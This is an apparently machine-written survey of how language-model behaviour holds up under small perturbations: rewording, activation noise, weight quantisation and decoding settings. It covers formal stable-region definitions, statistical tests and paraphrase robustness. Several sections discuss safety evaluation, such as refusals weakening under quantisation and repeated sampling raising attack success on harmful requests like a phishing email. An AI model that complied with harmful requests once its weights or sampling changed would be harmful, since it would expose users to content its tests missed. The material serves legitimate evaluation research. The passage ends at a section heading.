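# Stability of Model Behaviour under Small Perturbations: Defining, Measuring and Testing Stable Regions

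## What can be perturbed and what can change

A trained model is stable to the extent that its behaviour stays the same when something about the model or its surroundings changes slightly. Such a change, called a perturbation, can be a reworded question, noise in the model's internal numbers, a rounding of its parameters or a new setting in the software that runs it. A model's state is everything that determines what it does at a given moment, and its state space is the set of all possible states. A stable region for a chosen measure of behaviour is a set of states throughout which that measure changes by no more than a stated tolerance.

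The subject grew out of work on small networks in the 1990s and on image classifiers. Much current work concerns large language models, so we start with how one turns a prompt into a reply.

### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user types "Write a phishing email to a bank's customers" into a chat model. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training.

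The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of nearly every current language model, each layer has an attention part that moves information between token positions and a feed-forward part that works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These numbers and the other intermediate results of a run are the model's activations. Its weights are the parameters set during training, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Because layers only add to the stream, anything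 that enters it, including a disturbance, persists until a later layer cancels it.

From the final vector at the last position the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If token t has logit z(t), its probability is

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. A low temperature widens the lead of the top token and a high one evens the odds. Sampling draws the next token at random from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is what sampling approaches as T goes to zero. The chosen token joins the text, and the whole pass runs again for the next one.

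Because of this loop, a perturbation can have no visible effect for a while and then change the reply greatly. It shifts the probabilities a little at every step, but the greedy reply stays the same as long as the same token ranks first. Once a single token differs, the model continues from a different text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism for small changes of text or layout, which alter the probabilities and can flip an output near a decision boundary.

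### Where a perturbation can enter

The most familiar perturbations are changes to the input, such as a typo or a synonym. For AI agents, which act through software tools, the input also includes whatever the tools return. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of both kinds of input change, such as a user asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" and a database returning its columns in a new order.

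Researchers can perturb activations during a run by adding random noise to the residual stream at one layer, or by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction meant to push the model towards some behaviour. Ordinary engineering can also perturb activations. For example, some systems save memory by rounding the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens (its key–value, or KV, cache). *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures how this rounding affects refusals.

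Weights change through further training and through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*).

The remaining things that can be perturbed are the running conditions: temperature, numerical precision, context length and the deployment setting. A particular set of these conditions is an operating regime.

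These entry points overlap. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, point out that a small change to the embedding layer's weights and a small change to its input can produce the same vector, after which the computation is identical. But a change that is small at one entry point may be large at another. Swapping one word is a tiny edit to a reader but usually a large change in the embedding. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, only a small fraction of token swaps are negligible, such as "hi" with and without a space in front.

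### What can change

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −log p(t) over the tokens of a reference text, so it is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Outputs can be compared as probabilities or as finished answers. For probabilities the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the next-token distribution before the perturbation and Q the distribution after it, then

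KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) ).

This is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q takes probability away from the tokens that P favoured. For finished answers, one counts flips, which are prompts on which the answer changes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* counts only flips from refusal to compliance. It measures the share of prompts refused at 16-bit precision that the model complies with after rounding, so prompts that it did not refuse at 16-bit precision do not dilute the figure.

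A safety metric is a measured rate of unwanted behaviour. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, as judged by a scorer. The scorer may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic scorers on identical outputs. For the same 520 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9%, another gave 7.7%, and a human annotator gave 5.0%. The first classifier mostly missed compliance with requests for misinformation. The second counted dozens of refusals as compliance, largely because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

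Comparing a model before and after a perturbation therefore requires a fixed scorer, and even that may not be enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems whose true rate is 50%. The scorer is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rate averages 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the scorer's errors lower the first rate and raise the second. A perturbation that changed only the style of the replies could produce the same kind of gap.

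### When the measures disagree

Loss, outputs and safety metrics often change together, but they don't have to. In the earlier phishing example, we can assume for simplicity that the first token determines whether the model refuses or writes the email. At temperature 1, the model refuses with probability 0.9 before a perturbation and 0.6 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
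| Loss on the refusal (nats) | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Reply under greedy decoding | refusal | refusal |
| Chance that one sampled reply complies | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one of ten sampled replies complies | 65% | 99% |

The KL divergence is 0.23 nats, and the gap between the two logits has shrunk from 2.2 to 0.4. Greedy decoding still gives the same refusal, but sampling produces the email four times as often as before. A test based only on greedy replies would therefore record perfect stability.

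When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a likelihood-based score changed smoothly with the size of the noise. But the share of safe replies to a set of harmful requests stayed at exactly 100% up to a certain noise level, then began to fall.

Individual replies can also change while the averages barely change. Kaya rounded three small chat models to 8 bits, which moved their loss on reference text by at most 0.002 nats per token. Each model was then given a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it continued under greedy decoding. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the rounded models' replies matched the originals token for token, and the judged label (harmful or not) changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. These label changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by about one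 percentage point at most, within the noise. Kaya attributes the changed labels to greedy decoding. The forced opening leaves many replies finely balanced between compliance and refusal, so a slight disturbance can change one of the first tokens, and the rest of the reply may then comply or refuse.

A model that keeps good quality scores but refuses fewer harmful requests is a worry for developers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format and found nine in which text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst of these, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the main quality score rose by more than 8 points.

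A steady average can also hide a change in risk. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings. The attack success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. This raised the odds that someone who tries 49 times would succeed at least once.

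A model is stable only with respect to a particular measure, and a result for one measure is weak evidence about another. How much the results differ seems to depend a good deal on how many prompts lie near a boundary, which average loss does not measure.

### Where the subject comes from

The older of two lines of research concerns weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, looked for solutions that do not need precise weights. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and the network computes almost the same function. Weights in such a region need fewer bits to write down, which they took as a sign of a simple network that would do well on new data. In their stock-market experiments, networks at flat minima typically predicted the direction of the market correctly more often than a rival method did, but often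 had a larger squared error because their few mistakes were large.

The other line of research concerns inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it, and found that the change could be too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times larger left about half the digits correctly classified. These findings contradicted the natural assumption that a network treats near-identical inputs alike. Researchers are still studying how general the weakness is, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

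### Why stability matters for safety

A safety test covers very few states. AdvBench, the dataset that Wan and colleagues found reused most often across 76 red-teaming papers, contains 520 harmful requests. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, even with the weights and settings fixed. Developers and users nonetheless apply the test result to reworded prompts, other temperatures and compressed copies of the model that run on phones. For states near the tested ones, stability would justify this, but only if they lie in a region around the tested states that is stable for the safety metric in question. Often nobody has checked whether they do. Rabanser and colleagues note that standard agent benchmarks do not report how sensitive an agent is to changes in its input, and Kaya observes that 4-bit copies are usually tested only for capability.

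Stable behaviour can still be bad. A model that complies with every harmful request, however the user words it, has a steady attack success rate of 100%. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. They designed the score to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so a high score alone does not show that an agent performs well. Chen and colleagues accept earlier findings that adversarial examples can also sit in flat regions, where the model is confident and wrong. A safety claim therefore needs to show that behaviour is acceptable at the tested state and changes little around it.

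More stability is not always better. Replacing "process" with "person" in "How do I kill a process?" is a one-word edit that should change the answer. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier that gave the same output for every input could not tell its classes apart. Stability is desirable only under changes that should make no difference, and someone has to decide which changes those are before measuring it.

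## Writing down what counts as a stable region

Suppose a developer reports that a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests when its weights change slightly. One tester adds random noise to the weights, counts refusals and agrees. Another searches for the most damaging change of the same size and finds that refusals drop sharply. Both can be right, because the developer didn't specify what to test. A testable claim specifies the state perturbed, the size and distribution of the perturbation, the metric, the tolerance, the share of perturbations that must pass, and the operating regime.

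### The claim as a formula

Let s be the state, δ a perturbation drawn from a distribution D, M the metric, τ the tolerance, ρ the share of perturbations that may fail, and C the operating regime. The claim is then

A region around s counts as stable if, for every running condition c in C, P( |M(s + δ, c) − M(s, c)| ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − ρ, where δ is drawn from D. This means that, under each condition, a perturbation drawn from D changes M by more than τ with probability at most ρ.

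For weights and activations, s + δ is ordinary vector addition. For a prompt, it stands for the edited prompt, and D is a distribution over edits, such as the paraphrases that a particular model writes. A worst-case claim requires the inequality inside the brackets to hold for every δ up to a stated size, so it has no D or ρ.

A refusal test could fill in the parts like this:

| Part | Symbol | Refusal test |
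|---|---|---|
| State perturbed | s | the weights of a chat model with 7 billion parameters |
| Size and distribution | D | independent Gaussian noise on each weight, standard deviation 0.001 |
| Metric | M | attack success rate on the 520 AdvBench requests, with one fixed classifier as scorer |
| Tolerance | τ | 2 percentage points |
| Share that must pass | 1 − ρ | 90% of noise draws |
| Operating regime | C | greedy decoding, 16-bit precision, no added instructions |

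With θ for the weights and ASR for the attack success rate, the claim becomes

P( |ASR(θ + δ) − ASR(θ)| ≤ 0.02 ) ≥ 0.9.

If the original model complies with 26 of the 520 requests (5%), a noisy copy passes when it complies with 16 to 36 of them. A developer who worries only about increases can drop the absolute value. A developer who wants the model to be safe as well as stable also needs a ceiling on ASR(θ) itself.

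Changing one entry can reverse the result. With a tolerance of 2 points, for example, Kaya's 8-bit copies would pass if the metric were the overall rate of harmful replies but fail if it were the share of prompts whose label changed.

The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures length. If each of 10,000 coordinates changes by 0.01, the largest single change is 0.01 but the Euclidean length is 1. Lengths below are Euclidean. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d coordinates has a length close to σ√d, which is about 84 for the refusal test. Drawing uniformly from a ball in 10,000 dimensions in practice tests only perturbations of nearly full length, because the share of the ball's volume that lies within 99% of its radius is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

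The distribution is often the hardest entry to justify, because nobody knows how perturbations will arise in use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for such cases. It also distinguishes noise that is statistically the same for every input from noise that depends on the input. Typing errors depend on the words typed, and rounding errors depend on the weights rounded, so Gaussian noise is at best an approximation of either.

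### What each definition allows one to infer

Most published definitions fix only some of the six parts. The Lipschitz constant is the most demanding, because it limits the effect of every perturbation at once. In the form that *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives, a function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

If a model's output has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than τ/L can move it by more than τ. For example, if the gap between two logits is 2.2 and its Lipschitz constant is 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.55 can reverse the gap. A global constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only within a stated ball.

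Standard transformers have no global Lipschitz constant. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both come from the input, so doubling the input quadruples the scores. When the scores are large, a slight change can shift nearly all the attention from one token to another. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound grows with sequence length and the magnitude of the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* treats this as a minor limitation, since the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. A constant does exist for such a set, but it may be too large to be useful.

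Depth makes the problem worse. Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds another and add when their outputs are summed, and *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses these rules to bound a transformer layer by layer. Suppose every attention and feed-forward part has a constant of 1. Adding its output back to the residual stream gives a constant of up to 2. A model with 32 layers makes 64 such additions, so the bound is 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the guaranteed radius is practically zero. The true sensitivity may be far lower, because the bound is for the worst case, in which each part amplifies the disturbance in the direction that later parts amplify most.

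Local bounds can be tighter than global ones. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a local bound that depends on how attention is spread over the tokens. The softmax function responds most to a small change when two tokens share the attention equally, and hardly at all when one token has nearly all of it. A local constant measured on one prompt therefore may not hold for another.

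A more direct definition is the distance to the nearest change of output. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define it for a classifier that outputs the sign of f(x) as

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ such that f(x) · f(x + r) ≤ 0.

No perturbation shorter than Δ(x) changes the output, and at least one of exactly that length does. Δ(x) is hard to compute for a deep network. The length of a successful attack gives an upper bound on Δ(x) and a Lipschitz bound gives a lower one, but the gap between them is often wide.

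Fawzi and colleagues also show that a classifier can be perfectly accurate even when Δ(x) is tiny. In their example, square images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount *a* in one class and darker by *a* in the other. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels is always right, but shifting every pixel by *a* changes its answer. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction changes its answer only when the image is visibly different. Fawzi and colleagues summarise robustness as the average of Δ(x) over the data. For a safety claim, that average can hide a few prompts that lie very close to the boundary.

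Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set three further definitions side by side. For a loss ℓ and a set of permitted perturbations, they are:

- the worst case: the largest ℓ that any permitted perturbation produces
- the average: the mean of ℓ over perturbations drawn from a distribution
- the share: the smallest level u such that ℓ exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the draws

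Only the worst-case definition covers a perturbation that an attacker picks. The average loosely limits the share of draws that can have a large effect. If noise moves the attack success rate by 0.5 points on average, ignoring sign, then at most a quarter of the draws can move it by 2 points or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. But the average would be 0.5 whether every draw moved the rate by 0.5 points or one draw in a hundred moved it by 50 and the rest had no effect. The share definition distinguishes these two cases, but it does not measure how badly draws fail. If 90% of draws pass, the other 10% may fail slightly or completely.

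Robey and colleagues argue for measuring the share of perturbations that a model handles correctly. They think a few rare perturbations cause much of the accuracy loss in models trained against the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they asked for correct answers on 99% of the points in a ball around each image, and their method beat all the others they tried by six percentage points. Their argument is good when perturbations arise by chance, as with typos and rounding, but poor when somebody is searching for a failure, because a search can find the rare perturbations. Even ρ = 0 is not quite the worst case, as they point out, since it allows failures on a set of perturbations whose total probability is zero, such as a single point under any continuous distribution.

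### Why random and worst-case perturbations part ways

The gap between these definitions grows with the number of dimensions, as a linear score shows. Let f(x) = w·x + b in d = 10,000 dimensions, with ‖w‖ = 1, and let the sign of f decide the output. A state where f(x) = 1 lies at distance 1 from the boundary because w has length 1.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The most damaging perturbation of length 1 is δ = −w, which brings the score to zero. A random perturbation of length r is equally likely to point in any direction, so each of its d = 10,000 coordinates has the same average square. The squares sum to r², so that average is r²/d. The component along w has the same distribution as any coordinate, so the score changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation r/√d = r/100. Because d is large, this change is almost exactly normally distributed.

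| Length of random perturbation | Standard deviation of the change in score | Share that flips the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | practically none |
| 20 | 0.2 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 16% |

With random noise of length 20, a flip requires the score to fall by five standard deviations. If every entry of w is 0.01, the worst perturbation changes each coordinate by only 0.01, but all 10,000 changes lower the score. Random noise of length 20 typically changes each coordinate by about 0.2, twenty times as much, but only about half of the changes lower the score and the rest raise it.

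At length 20, the definitions describe this one score very differently:

| Definition | Value |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1 |
| Distance to the nearest change of output | 1 |
| Largest change in score at length 20 | 20 |
| Average change in score at length 20, ignoring sign | 0.16 |
| Share of random perturbations of length 20 that leave the output unchanged | 99.99997% |

Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers in general, robustness to random noise exceeds the distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √d. They define this robustness as the largest length at which at most a chosen share of random perturbations flips the output. If that share is 1%, the length in this example is 43. They offer the √d factor as an explanation for the gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between random noise and adversarial distortions in neural networks.

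Neural networks are not linear, so the calculation applies to them only roughly. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only a little, and found that these too resist random noise. A boundary that bends sharply around the state could make random noise more harmful than the linear formula predicts. The paper also covers the case between the two extremes, where an attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. For the linear score, the attacker then needs a perturbation of length about √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 100, so even partial control over a perturbation is much more dangerous than chance.

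### How many random directions a claim needs

Random tests can still support a claim about what share of directions pass, and they need few draws. If only 90% of directions pass, the chance that 44 independent draws all pass is 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.0097, just under 1%, and the chance is smaller if fewer directions pass. So a tester who sees 44 passes out of 44 can say with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions pass. 43 draws would be slightly too few, because the chance would be 0.0108. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the weight space. For the refusal test, 44 noisy copies answering 520 requests each would produce 22,880 replies.

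The general method is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If x of n draws pass, the lower limit on the true share is the value p at which the chance of seeing x or more passes equals the error rate γ:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = γ, summed over k from x to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. When every draw passes, only the term pⁿ remains and the limit is γ^(1/n). The bound uses exact binomial probabilities, so it also holds for small samples. Establishing 90% takes 64 draws with one failure and 81 with two. Higher shares require more draws. With no failures, a claim of over 99% takes 459 draws and one of over 99.9% takes 4,603. The tester must fix the number of draws beforehand, since adding draws until the result looks good invalidates the guarantee.

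Chen and colleagues use the two-sided version, which also gives an upper limit and assigns half of the error rate to it. This version requires 51 passes out of 51, instead of 44 out of 44. They drew 100,000 samples and reported with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, noise of size 0.01 leaves the AdvBench score unchanged in over 90% of directions. But their appendix describes the score as constant only up to a noise size of 0.001, so the size in this claim is unclear, although the share, metric and tolerance are clear.

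The 99% means that if 90% of directions or fewer pass, at most one such test in a hundred will wrongly conclude that more do. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticises the resulting statement as a probability about a probability, and points out that no finite sample can verify the actual share of directions that pass. The objection is correct, but it applies to most statistical estimates, and a developer can make the error rate as small as the budget allows. A more important limitation is that the confidence applies only to the distribution sampled. If 44 paraphrases by one model all pass, the result holds for that model's paraphrases but may not hold for what users type.

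A larger sample does not help with the worst direction. In the earlier linear score example, at length 20, a test with 100,000 draws would find no flip about 97% of the time, and the tester could then claim that over 99.995% of directions pass. A perturbation of length 1 in the worst direction would still flip the output. The Clopper–Pearson bound limits the total probability of the failing directions, but the worst direction can lie in a set whose probability is almost zero. Finding a failing direction that rare usually takes a deliberate search, and showing that none exists takes a proof. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in weight space, the models lost all the tested capabilities at the smallest step plotted.

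### Regions of low loss and basins of attraction

Researchers often call a stable region a basin. The word comes from dynamical systems theory, the study of how states change over time, but it has a different meaning there.

The classical definition of stability in that field comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose 1892 memoir is best known in a French translation, Liapounoff (1907), *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement*. A motion is stable with respect to certain chosen quantities if, for any limits on those quantities, however tight, a small enough initial disturbance keeps them within those limits at all later times. For example, a body on a circular orbit under gravity is stable in its distance from the centre and in its speed, but unstable in its coordinates. A slight push changes the time it takes to go round, so it runs ahead or falls behind until it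 is on the opposite side of the circle from where it would have been. Leine, in *The historical development of classical stability concepts*, notes that the modern definition refers to the state instead of to chosen quantities. Lyapunov's older version is closer to what a model developer needs, because it includes a metric.

In another respect, Lyapunov's definition is too weak for the purpose, because it requires only that some size of disturbance exists for each tolerance. The logits of a standard transformer vary continuously with its weights, so for a fixed prompt and a single pass such a size always exists, however fragile the model is. In Lyapunov's setting, the condition is hard to meet because it must hold "at all later times". For a fixed model, useful claims about stability depend on the actual numbers for size and tolerance.

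Lyapunov treated return to the original motion as a separate, stronger property, and basins of attraction depend on it. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, define a state's basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which the system converges to that state. They picture a marble on a curved track in honey. The marble rolls back to the bottom if a push leaves it inside the basin.

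When a perturbation such as rounding moves a deployed model's weights within a region of low loss, the weights stay where they are, and the model is stable only in the sense that its loss has hardly changed. A basin of attraction, by contrast, can contain very poor models. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can start from random weights and end at a good minimum, so that minimum's basin includes the random weights, even though the model there is useless. Further training on the same data may bring a disturbed model back to low loss, but where the loss is flat, no slope leads it back to its original weights. Training on other data follows a different loss surface.

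Even so, Menck and colleagues' method of measuring a basin carries over well. Their basin stability is the volume of the basin as a share of a chosen set of states. They draw T starting points at random from that set and count how many return. If S is the share that returns, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), which is below 0.023 for 500 draws. When every draw returns, this formula wrongly gives an error of zero. If all 500 draws return, the Clopper–Pearson bound instead gives 99% confidence that more than 99% of states in the set return.

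They introduced the measure because local slopes can be misleading. In their simplified model of the Amazon, tree cover can settle into either forest or savanna, and the forest dies if cover falls below a critical level. As the climate dries, this level rises, so a smaller loss of trees is enough to turn forest into savanna. Yet the forest recovers from a tiny disturbance at the same speed until the forest state disappears, so measurements taken very close to that state can't show that the critical level is getting closer.

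### A single measure for inputs and weights

The same problem affects the most direct attempt so far to cover inputs and weights with one number. At the EACL conference on computational linguistics, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, proposed a measure called First order local Influence, or FI. The perturbation ω can act on a single weight, the colour values of a pixel or a dimension of a token's embedding. Let f be −log of the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer. FI is the largest possible ratio of the squared change in f to the squared distance moved, as the perturbation shrinks towards zero. The distance here is how far the output probabilities move, whatever the size of ω. When the matrix G below is invertible, this gives

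FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f, where G = Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) ∇log P(y)ᵀ,

with the gradients taken with respect to ω and the sum running over the possible answers y. If someone rescales a weight and adjusts the computation so that the model's function stays the same, an ordinary gradient changes but FI does not.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the parts with the highest FI are fragile. Masking the ten highest-scoring pixels cut the accuracy of Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, from 81% to 32% on one task, while masking ten random pixels made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, perturbing the 0.1% of embedding dimensions with the highest FI cut average accuracy on four subjects from 82.3% to 73.7%. Choosing the dimensions by gradient size instead cut it to 74.6%, so here FI, the more elaborate measure, made a difference of less than one percentage point.

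Results for weights varied by model. Setting 6% of Qwen2-7B's weights to zero lowered its win rate against a reference model from 41% to 3% when the weights were selected using FI, and to 35% when they were selected at random. Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 42% to 40% with FI and to 38% with random selection, so removing the weights selected using FI did no more damage than removing random ones.

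FI specifies a state and a metric, but no size, tolerance, share or operating regime. It can therefore rank the parts of a model by fragility but cannot show how far a stable region extends. It also needs gradients, so it cannot be used on models that are available only through an interface. Dai and colleagues tested it on accuracy and reply quality, but not on any safety metric.

Refusals would expose a further difficulty. Suppose there are only two outcomes, refusal with probability p and compliance with probability 1 − p, and let p′ be the rate at which p changes with some weight. Then the squared gradient of f is p′²/p² and G is p′²/(p(1 − p)), so

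FI = (1 − p)/p.

The rate p′ cancels out, so at p = 0.9 every weight that affects refusal at all gets the same score of 0.11, whether its effect is large or barely detectable. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping tokens into two classes to study toxic language, but with two classes FI gives the same score to every weight that has any effect. Their multiple-choice experiments avoided this problem because they had four possible answers.

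Other single-number measures are hard to compare between tasks. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how fast the higher derivatives with respect to the input grow. Networks that did well had values of about 1.5 to 2 on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents, and about −3 on handwritten digits. A threshold set on one task would be meaningless on the other.

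## Testing whether answers and actions survive rewording

Testing whether a model's behaviour survives rewording requires a distribution of rewordings, which usually comes from another language model. The tester has that second model write several versions of each prompt, checks that they keep the meaning, runs each version several times on the model being tested, and scores all the replies with the same scorer. The tester then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the wording and how much from chance.

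### Writing the variants and checking their meaning

A tester can reword either the template or the question in a benchmark prompt. The template contains the instructions, the labels on the answer options and the required form of the reply. The question changes from item to item. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had GPT-4o write 12 templates and left the questions unchanged. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded the questions and kept the answer options word for word. A model can be stable under one of these perturbations but not the other.

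Rabanser and colleagues tested agents by rewording whole tasks at four strengths, from swapped synonyms to a "naturalistic" style that imitates hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their main results use five naturalistic versions of each task.

A paraphrase can drift by adding, dropping or altering something that matters. Navarro Carranza's automatic checks required each paraphrase to be non-empty, differ from the original and be at least 60% as long. These checks don't compare meanings, and manual inspection found paraphrases that had gained or lost information. If a question's paraphrase still failed the checks after the permitted retries, the question stayed in the test in its original wording, which makes any effect of rewording look smaller.

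Drift between a question and its reworded version usually makes a model look fragile, because its answer is still graded against the original question's key. Drift can also make a model look robust by making the question easier. One of Rabanser and colleagues' sample tasks asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A naturalistic version mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. A reviewer should therefore check that the two versions give the same information as well as have the same answer.

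### Running and scoring them

Repeated runs matter even at temperature zero, because numerical effects in the serving software can change the reply to an identical prompt. If a tester runs each version once and the answer changes, either the rewording or run-to-run variation could be the cause.

Scoring can introduce instability of its own. For multiple-choice questions, one common method computes the log-likelihood of each answer option, which is the log of the probability that the model gives to that option's text, and counts the option with the highest value as the model's choice. This method doesn't use a written reply. Another method searches the reply for a letter. A parser that takes the first capital letter it finds will read "Answer: C" as A, a common error that Navarro Carranza's program had to avoid. With such a parser, a model that phrases its replies differently under different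 templates can appear to change its answer when only the phrasing has changed.

### Separating wording from chance

Suppose an airline's agent approves a refund in all ten runs with the original wording but in only four of ten with a paraphrase. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test of whether such a difference is larger than chance would explain. The test needs only samples of replies, so it works even for models that are available only through an interface.

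The tester draws k replies y₁, …, yₖ to the original prompt and k replies y′₁, …, y′ₖ to the reworded one. A function s measures the similarity of two replies, which gives two collections of numbers:

P₀ = { s(yᵢ, yⱼ) : i < j }, for pairs of original replies

P₁ = { s(yᵢ, y′ⱼ) : all i and j }, for pairs of one original and one reworded reply.

P₀ shows how much replies to the same prompt differ by chance. If the wording has no effect, P₁ should look much like P₀. The effect size T is a distance, chosen by the tester, between the two collections. To judge whether T is unusually large, the tester pools all 2k replies, splits them at random into two groups of k, computes T again and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose T is at least as large as the observed value.

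In the refund example, let s be 1 when two replies make the same decision and 0 otherwise, and let T be the gap between the average similarities. The original replies all agree, so P₀ averages 1. 40% of the mixed pairs agree, so P₁ averages 0.4 and T is 0.6. A random split reaches 0.6 only if all six denials are in the second group. That happens in 1,001 of the 184,756 possible splits, so p is about 0.005.

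If each wording is run five times instead of ten, with approvals in all five runs of one wording and two of the other, T is still 0.6 but p rises to 0.083. Five runs per wording are therefore too few to establish even a change this large on a single task at the usual 5% level, though they can be enough for an average over many tasks.

The test can miss a large change if the original replies are evenly split. Suppose the agent approves five of ten requests in the original wording and ten of ten in the paraphrase. P₀ averages 0.44 and P₁ averages 0.50, so T is only 0.06 and p is about 0.65. T is small because an even mix of approvals and denials agrees half the time with any other mix. Swapping the roles of the two prompts raises T to 0.5 and lowers p to 0.016. A tester can run the test in both directions and halve the significance threshold to allow for the second try. For a yes-or-no outcome,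 comparing the two approval counts directly is easier. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for this, gives p = 0.03.

For free text, s usually compares embeddings, here vectors that represent whole replies. Rauba and colleagues assume that embeddings preserve meaning, in the sense that if people judge two pairs of replies equally similar, the distance between the replies is the same in each pair, up to a consistent rescaling. This assumption may fail where it matters most, since an embedding may place "I have approved the refund" close to "I have not approved the refund", which differs by one word.

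A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the effect. A trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value with thousands of runs, while a serious difference may not with only three. A large p-value is therefore poor evidence of stability. To claim stability, the tester needs to compare an upper confidence limit on the effect with the tolerance. Testing many prompts also produces false alarms, about 25 in 500 comparisons at the 5% level even if wording never matters.

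Rauba and colleagues also applied the test to changes that should affect a model's replies and changes that should not. They tested eight models and set the threshold so that the test flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes. It flagged between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, depending on the model. The models may have responded to irrelevant changes nearly as much as to relevant ones, or the test may have been too weak to tell them apart.

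### How much does wording matter?

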